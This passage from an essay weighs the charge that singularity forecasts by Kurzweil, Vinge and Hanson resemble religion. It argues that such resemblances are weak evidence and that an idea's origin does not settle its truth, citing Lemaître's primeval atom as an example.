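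Kurzweil himself provides much of the evidence for comparing the singularity to religion. He calls death a tragedy that people can now overcome, plans a "version 2.0" of the human body, and regards evolution as a spiritual process that moves ever closer to God. Vinge ends his paper with the physicist Freeman Dyson's description of God as what mind becomes when people can no longer comprehend it. The comparison does not work for Hanson, whose ems work long hours for low pay and offer nobody salvation. He expects them to be more religious than people are now, but this is only a prediction about their habits.

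Similar patterns appear in the rival accounts. Keidanren's five liberations also promise a better world after a period of suffering, and Schwab warns that humanity has little time to choose the right path. A critic who looked hard enough could find a lost paradise in Gordon's century of great inventions. Such patterns are so easy to find that they are weak evidence for or against a forecast.

An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who first proposed that the universe expanded from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the theory because it resembled the creation story. Observations later supported it. The singularity's religious appeal is a good reason to discount its popularity, since people may believe in it for comfort. But that appeal does not refute Good's brief argument that machines able to do research could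 speed up research, which does not rely on any religious idea. Authors' interests deserve more attention when outsiders cannot check the evidence, as with the redacted parts of METR's report on Anthropic. Anyone can examine Gordon's productivity figures or Hanson's reasoning about wages without knowing what either man hopes for.
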